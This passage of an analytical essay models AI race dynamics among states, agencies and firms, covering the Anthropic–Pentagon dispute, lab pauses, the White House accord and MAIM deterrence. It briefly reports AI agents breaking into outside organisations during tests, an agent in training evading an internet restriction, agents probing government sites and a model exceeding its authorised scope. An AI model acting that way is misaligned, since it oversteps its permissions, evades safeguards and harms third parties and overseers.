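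Companies also benefit from the belief that a lead will last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. In the RAND model, a lead that disappears quickly makes second place more valuable. If B is 6 instead of 2, a state gains only 0.8 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so it should stay at baseline even when c is 1.2. Companies that profit from acceleration have little reason to point this out. However, Abiri's figures describe systems the public can test, and a short lead could be worth much more if the winner's AI could improve itself quickly.

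Talk of a race can also weaken people in the rival country who want caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when the Trump administration published a plan that opens with a race for "global dominance". According to Lu, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it suggests how a sales pitch in Washington could make China more likely to race.

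### Several companies in one country

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, the number of companies matters as well as the number of states. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

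They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational, because dropping out would not protect a firm from a disaster that another firm caused. In smaller markets, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

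Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar idea. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe in one laboratory destroys the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total, so its bias ratio relative to the whole industry is 3. A laboratory that finishes earlier is also more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the three race through the final, most dangerous stage in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the stage would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

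In this calculation, a racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if it cut the total hazard by 0.083. The desire to win accounts for all but 0.0075 of that figure, and the remainder comes from impatience and disregard for the other laboratories. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap in risk, down from over 90 per cent.

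Competition can hasten or delay product releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release products too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

Unlike models of races between states, these models treat companies as players. A government may prefer baseline development while three of its companies each prefer to accelerate, and the rival state will see only how fast the country is moving. Merging the companies could slow them down, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that sometimes help. But a merger would increase the danger of a domestic coup that Katzke and Futerman describe. Buying from several suppliers, which Forethought proposes as a protection against coups, may speed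 up the race.

### A supplier that refused

A supplier can also be more cautious than its government. In early 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating a $200 million contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February it rejected Defence Secretary Hegseth's demand to drop them.

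In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label kept Claude out of the Pentagon's contracts and stopped other contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different decisions.

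| Date in 2026 | Decision or request |
|---|---|
| March | A judge in California temporarily blocks one designation |
| April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the other in force |
| August | The California court rules the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government urges the full court to refuse one |

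Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the October request, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports the government's reply.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons. He argued that because the military's suppliers mostly develop weapons, a tool they can't use for that purpose puts the supply chain at risk. The restrictions he described are much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for.

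The majority judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those cases.

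Anthropic says the government punished it for publicly criticising military uses of AI, and stretched a law meant for hostile foreign companies to cover any contractor. Judge Rita Lin, in California, agreed about the motive, finding that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of the company and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its own model. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

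An army has good reason not to rely on a supplier that might refuse a task during a war. That is a strong argument against buying Claude, but a weaker one for forbidding other contractors to use it for defence work unrelated to Anthropic's exceptions. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because no voter chose its executives, and the limits it set would have bound commanders who answer to an elected government.

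The dispute undermines the RAND model's assumption that companies follow national priorities, but it also shows how much pressure a government can apply. It probably did little to slow military AI, since by May the Pentagon had signed major deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, though no court has tested that figure. The company could afford to refuse because the disputed contract was worth about 0.25 per cent of the $81.3 billion it raised when it listed its shares in November. A company that sold only to the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

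Anthropic's limits also concerned how the military used its models, and the company could keep those limits while developing new models as fast as before. So a supplier can be more cautious than its government about weapons and still race its competitors to develop new models.

### The National Security Agency's exception

The NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Anthropic's products while the Pentagon was arguing in court that they endangered national security. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that two sources told Axios in April that the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its ability to hack. The *Financial Times* later reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers there to help. The NSA would neither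 confirm nor deny this, and Anthropic did not comment.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it wanted something different from Anthropic. Michael complained about terms that kept Claude out of weapons work, whereas a person close to the arrangement told the *Financial Times* that Mythos would help the NSA get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover hacking foreign networks. Anthropic had presented Mythos as a tool for defence, and its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The NSA could use the same ability either to fix flaws or to exploit them.

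Michael's explanation to CNBC in May was that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling together. In June the White House imposed limits, and parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). According to CNBC, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed.

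### The pauses of August and September

AI companies also slowed their own work in 2026 after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's "Path to Astra", the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

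OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters.

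The contractor example suggests one reason for this restraint. After a break-in, the company responsible faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it bears far more of the damage than it would if nobody could trace the harm. The executives may also have been frightened by what they saw. Neither explanation implies that companies would pause for a danger that was not yet apparent, or one that would mostly harm other people.

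A pause by one company also slows development less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the speed that is best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for coordination across the industry, and Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier". Between its two pauses, however, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

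### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who was promising at the time not to slow AI down. Four days earlier, the appeals court had allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding Anthropic as a risk. The accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Trump called the voluntary agreement "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and the Associated Press reported it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

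Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could make the companies take more care, but in his model this helps only a little. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, five times the share he assumes, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. His model does not include auditors who delay a release until a company fixes a fault. Such auditors would affect speed as well as care.

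Audits do help the state see how carefully a supplier works. In the testing example, a contractor that bears a quarter of the damage is 15 better off if it skips the tests. If auditors always noticed and the state imposed a fine of more than 15, the contractor would test. If they noticed half the time, the fine would have to exceed 30. The accord contains no fine, so the contractor would still skip the tests unless a bad audit made it lose customers or contracts.

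## How separate interests become one national decision

Leaders, military services, intelligence agencies, contractors and testers may all want an AI programme to move at different speeds, but the country ends up with a single speed. That speed depends partly on what each of them wants and partly on whose agreement the government needs before it can act.

### Five bodies and four rules

Suppose five bodies have a say in whether a country accelerates. Their bias ratios are 1.1 for the leader, 2.0 for a military service, 1.6 for a contractor, 1.4 for the intelligence agency and 0.5 for the test office. The test office's ratio is low because testers get the blame for accidents and little of the credit for speed. If the rival is cautious and the shared disaster cost, c, is 2, any body with a ratio above 1.25 prefers to race, so the military service, the contractor and the intelligence agency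 are in favour and the leader and the test office are against.

Under each of four simple rules, the decision comes down to one of the five.

| Rule | Body whose view decides | Its bias ratio | Country accelerates if c is below | Choice at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader decides alone | Leader | 1.1 | 1.76 | Baseline |
| All five must agree to accelerate | Test office | 0.5 | 0.8 | Baseline |
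| A majority decides | Intelligence agency | 1.4 | 2.24 | Accelerated |
| Any one body can accelerate | Military service | 2.0 | 3.2 | Accelerated |

The five bodies have the same preferences in every row. A foreign analyst who saw only the outcomes might conclude that one country was careful and another aggressive, although the same people could be running both. The last rule roughly describes a country whose companies can each start a dangerous training run without asking anybody.

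An unbiased leader would accelerate if c were below 1.6. None of the four rules matches that. The leader with a ratio of 1.1 comes closest, wrongly accelerating only when c is between 1.6 and 1.76. The rule that all must agree can instead prevent acceleration that would benefit the country. At c = 1.2, the test office keeps the country at baseline although acceleration is the national optimum. This leaves the country 0.4 worse off but the two countries together 2.4 better off.

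Governments bargain more often than they vote. If the five could trade favours, such as money for another programme, they might settle on the option with the highest combined value to them. If they had equal influence, the country would race, because their average ratio is 1.32. The leader would need more than 3.3 times as much influence as each of the others to bring the weighted average below 1.25.

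The choice of rule matters only while the rival is cautious, because all five bodies, including the test office, would race against a racing rival. The rules disagree again if a second racing country adds to the danger. If it lowers each country's payoff by a further 2, the tipping point against a racing rival is also 1.25, and the four rules give the same answers as in the table.

### Veto players

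A veto player is a person or body whose consent a decision needs before it can take effect. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players and when their aims differ more. Adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference. Among the five bodies, the test office and the military service are at opposite extremes, so giving the leader a veto as well would change nothing.

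Vetoes protect whatever policy is already in place. In the table, requiring everyone to agree produces caution only because the country starts at baseline. If it had begun accelerating two years ago and now needed the consent of all five to slow down, the military service would refuse as long as c was below 3.2, and the race would continue. For any c between 0.8 and 3.2, a country in which all five have a veto keeps its existing policy. If new evidence raised c from 1 to 3, the leader, the intelligence agency and the contractor would turn against the race, but the service would still block a slowdown.

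Tsebelis also argues that officials gain freedom when many veto players would have to agree to overrule them. If the president, Senate and House of Representatives cannot agree on a new law about testing AI weapons, the Pentagon is left to interpret the old one. A country with many vetoes at the top can therefore come close to letting any single body act alone at lower levels. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 moved in that direction by letting a board waive any testing rule that Congress had not written into law, so American testers now keep a veto only where Congress gave them one.

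### The unilateralist's curse

When any one body can act alone, the outcome can be bad even if nobody is biased. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. They imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each person judges the step's value with some error. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the step happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

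To see how large the effect can be, suppose all five bodies have a ratio of 1 and want only what is best for the country. Each estimates c with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and favours acceleration if its estimate is below 1.6. The table shows how often the country accelerates when this is against its interests (c = 2) and when it is in its interests (c = 1.2).

| Rule | Chance of accelerating if c = 2 | Chance of accelerating if c = 1.2 |
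|---|---|---|
| The leader decides alone | 21% | 79% |
| All five must agree to accelerate | 0.04% | 30% |
| A majority decides | 7% | 93% |
| Any one body can accelerate | 70% | more than 99.9% |
| The five average their estimates | 4% | 96% |

If any one body can act alone, a country races by mistake 70 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as a country with one honest leader. Requiring all the bodies to agree makes the country miss most of the occasions when acceleration would serve it.

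Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by sharing their evidence before anyone acts, treating the others' reluctance as a sign that they may be mistaken, or deferring to a rule such as a majority vote. Averaging the estimates does best in the table because it uses all the evidence.

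A majority vote prevents most mistakes here, whereas in the earlier example it caused the race. Voting cancels errors that differ between voters, but not interests that they share. It can also fail when voters rely on the same evidence. In 1960, American agencies made separate forecasts of Soviet missiles, and all were too high because they relied on the same few test launches. Five bodies that use one estimate of c do barely better than one body. Averaging also fails if some of them exaggerate to move the average.

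### The case for a single player

The political scientist Stephen Krasner replied to Allison's account of bargaining officials in 1972, within a year of *Essence of Decision*. His *Are Bureaucracies Important?* argued that a president is far more than one bargainer among several, because he picks most of the others, decides whose advice he hears, and can overrule them. Agencies set policy by themselves only where he is not paying attention, and his attention reflects what he cares about. Krasner also thought that blaming bureaucracy was dangerous in a democracy because it lets elected leaders escape responsibility for their choices.

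In the five-body example, one appointment is enough to support his case. If the leader with a ratio of 1.1 replaces the intelligence chief with someone who agrees with her, a three-to-two majority for racing becomes a three-to-two majority for caution. But officials often come to want what their departments want. If the new chief starts at 1.1 and drifts above 1.25 after a few years of running the agency, the majority favors racing again.

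Krasner's point about appointments applies to slow decisions as well as fast ones, since an appointee stays in the job for years. But it covers only part of an AI programme, because a president does not appoint the executives of AI companies, and career officers write weapons requirements long before a political appointee sees them.

His point about overruling depends on the leader's attention, which is a serious limit when a programme involves thousands of small choices. A president who follows a blockade hour by hour will not give a test schedule the same attention for eight years. McNamara cared about locks on missiles and had the authority to order them, but he did not know that crews could launch without a code from outside.

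In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them "require substantial reformulation". They argued that the bureaucratic politics model, one of the alternatives to treating the state as a single player, has so many variables that its predictions are hard to determine, and that it neglects the president's authority over the people he bargains with. But they also found Allison's rational policy model too crude, partly because it paid too little attention to how a rational state would respond to uncertainty and to its rival's strategy.

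Their criticism concerns the models, so it applies to any decision, fast or slow. It does not show that states behave as single players, but it does mean that a critic of race models has to do more than point out that governments contain rival agencies. The same five bodies produced caution under two rules and a race under the other two, so "bureaucratic politics" yields no prediction about an AI race until somebody specifies who takes part, what they want and how they decide.

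Treating a state as a single player is much more realistic in a crisis. The political scientist Charles Hermann argued in the 1960s that a sudden threat and a short deadline shift decisions to a small group at the top. Kennedy settled on the blockade of Cuba after several days of secret meetings with a handful of advisers. Most agencies had no chance to lobby for their own interests, and the president followed the details himself.

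During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy did not control everything his government did. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. Nobody had thought to cancel the flight. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. Each leader could have mistaken an act the other had not ordered for a deliberate step towards war.

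Most choices about AI development resemble the Minuteman locks more than the blockade. Laboratories train models over months and build data centres over years, which gives every interested body time to influence the details. A crisis could still arise, for example if one country discovered that the other was close to a decisive system. The leader would then take charge but would have to choose among systems and plans that the services and companies had already prepared.

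The simplest argument for treating a country as a single player is that it keeps the model small. The RAND game describes a country with the four numbers A, B, c and x. Giving each of five bodies a bias ratio and a private gain adds ten more numbers per country, even before the analyst chooses a decision rule. With that many unknowns, an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards. The RAND game, by contrast, can be shown to be clearly wrong, because it predicts that a country facing a cautious rival will not accelerate if c is above 1.6. This advantage is as great for slow decisions as for crises, but the drawback is greater for slow decisions because the interests that the model leaves out have more time to influence them.

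### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has tried to put one group in charge of federal AI policy. On 4 October 2026 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defended the exclusion of Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

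The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force will commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, will lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael will run a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement.

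The Force has very little power of its own. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Their job under the charter is to recommend improvements within agencies' existing authority, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports from a *Wall Street Journal* article. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. In Tsebelis's terms, the Force is not a veto player, because no company or agency needs its consent to act.

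It may still improve what the government knows. Michael's committee is to design a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning carries no specific penalty for now, although the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require such reports.

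Michael, who is designing the reporting system, comes from the department that has been fighting Anthropic in court. Companies may hesitate to report an accident quickly if they think the Pentagon will use the report against them in a contract dispute. Michael could reduce that fear by promising to keep the reports away from the officials who buy AI.

Other parts of the government have started to organise themselves around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had set up by a memorandum of 13 October. Its jobs include sorting out overlapping investigations within the department and serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum tells prosecutors to notify the task force "from time to time" when it asks, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s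 New Super Intelligence Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that they can skip this in an emergency. Since one department needs a special body to track its own AI cases, a temporary White House group will probably struggle to track every department's.

Krasner would still have reason to take the Force seriously, because Trump chose its leaders, they report directly to his office, and the arrangement brings AI to his attention. If he follows its work closely, he could settle disputes that agencies would otherwise settle for themselves. But central control makes a country more cautious only if the leader is more cautious than the people he or she overrules. A leader with a ratio of 1.1 prevents a race by overruling the majority of the five bodies, whereas one with a ratio of 1.5 starts a race by overruling the test office's veto.

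The Force's leaders appear to favour speed. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". None of its four leaders runs an office whose main job is testing AI. Its report to the president is to cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks of the technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the plan lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. A later president could abolish the group as easily as Trump abolished Biden's order, so it gives a rival little assurance about long-term American policy.

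### Whether a decision binds every agency

A government may make a clear decision and still fail to carry it out. The most worrying precedent for an AI agreement is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was one of three official custodians of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. A new organisation called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical agency, developed weapons alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

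In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Foreign officials learned the scale of the country's biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Party's leaders had approved and funded the programme, so the agencies running it were not defying their government. For most of the programme's history, the Soviet Union behaved much like a single player that signed a treaty and cheated. Secrecy inside the state helped it act as one, because scientists and officials who might have objected knew only their own part of the work.

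Treating the state as a single player fits the end of the Soviet programme much less well. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that in 1990 he drafted an order for Mikhail Gorbachev that would have ended Biopreparat's weapons work. He says that his superior, Yury Kalinin, added a paragraph telling the organisation to keep its plants ready to resume production, and that Gorbachev signed the order with the paragraph in it. Alibek was a defector with a reputation to rebuild, but his account fits what followed. When British and American inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts gave evasive answers and kept some rooms closed.

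Boris Yeltsin admitted the existence of the biological weapons programme in 1992 and banned it. He appointed Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had spent his career in the chemical weapons programme, to oversee the ban. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and in 2021 the US State Department judged that it still had an offensive programme. Outsiders cannot tell whether later Russian presidents wanted the programme or whether the army continued it despite Yeltsin's ban.

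An American case gives clearer evidence of disobedience, because the president had made a decision and part of his government ignored it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in early 1970, and ordered the government to destroy its stocks. CIA officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory freezer, a tiny amount by Soviet standards but enough to kill thousands of people. The agency's director, William Colby, found out and told Congress in 1975.

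Even a small chance of disobedience can damage an agreement on AI. Suppose a country trusts the rival's leader, but thinks that each of five bodies under her has an independent 5 per cent chance of secretly accelerating against her orders. The chance that at least one does is 23 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which a country starts to race when c = 2. With four such bodies, the chance is 19 per cent, and the country stays cautious. This assumes that one body's secret project is as dangerous as a national one, which would be true of an AI company with its own data centres but not of a single officer with few resources.

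The rival may also misread the discovery. It would probably treat one agency's secret project as the whole state's plan, a tendency Jervis observed in governments in general, and the Soviet case would give it good reason to do so.

### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on deterrence than on agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the contractor Scale AI, proposed a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert attacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from making such a bid. The name recalls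 mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers do not attack because they expect to be destroyed in return.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the main powers are already close to this situation, because a large data centre is hard to protect. To make the situation more stable, they want states to tell each other which steps would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid attacks based on false alarms.

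MAIM could stop a rival state's AI project through sabotage or deterrence. Sabotage can work even if the state is not a single player, because a ruined data centre cannot train models, regardless of whether the president, a general or a company's chief executive wanted the project. Deterrence requires something close to a single player, because the people who can halt the project must be the ones who fear the attack.

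In the five-body example, the threat needed to prevent racing depends on who decides. Suppose that accelerating would bring sabotage with an expected cost of s to the country, on top of c = 2. A body then favours racing against a cautious rival only if 1.6r exceeds 2 + s. The leader already prefers caution, so no threat is necessary if she decides alone. If a majority decides, s must exceed 0.24 to change the intelligence agency's mind. If any one body can act, s must exceed 1.2 to restrain the military service. If the service would feel only a fifth of the damage, s must exceed 6, which is as much as the country could expect from mutual caution. A threat large enough to restrain the most reckless body could therefore be far out of proportion to the danger for everyone else.

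Critics of MAIM have focused on other weaknesses. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that AI progress is too hard to observe, so a state might miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened. Others doubt that sabotage would delay a determined state for long, since the state could spread its computing power over many sites or bury it. They also worry that the threat of sabotage would encourage early attacks.

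Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines or perfect intelligence, and that a state would not need to be certain of an attack to hold back. They also argue that a project to automate AI research would involve too many people and too much equipment to go completely unnoticed. They think the alternatives have the same problem, because a treaty would also need ways to detect and punish violations.

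A divided state is less able to keep a project secret than a united one, since people who dislike the project are more likely to reveal it. Pasechnik and Alibek both told foreign governments about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme they had helped to run. But Pasechnik did not defect until about 16 years after it was founded, and an AI race could be over much sooner. Disunity also makes a project harder for its own government to stop.

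Sabotage and military strikes have not reliably persuaded governments to stop nuclear projects. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme on a larger scale, and Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 article that the attack had triggered it. Both governments knew what had happened and had firm control of the projects. So even when a leader can stop a project, an attack may give her more reason to continue and strengthen the position of officials who warned her about the enemy.

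A deterrent threat also contains a promise that a state will be safe if it stops. If a leader ordered her service to stop and it carried on in secret, that promise would not protect her country, because the rival would attack anyway. She and her public would see an unprovoked strike on a country that had kept its word, and the service that had disobeyed her would be among those urging her to retaliate. Inspections of individual data centres would protect both sides better than her assurances, because inspectors could check the service and the companies directly. She might also learn from the inspectors what her own government was doing.
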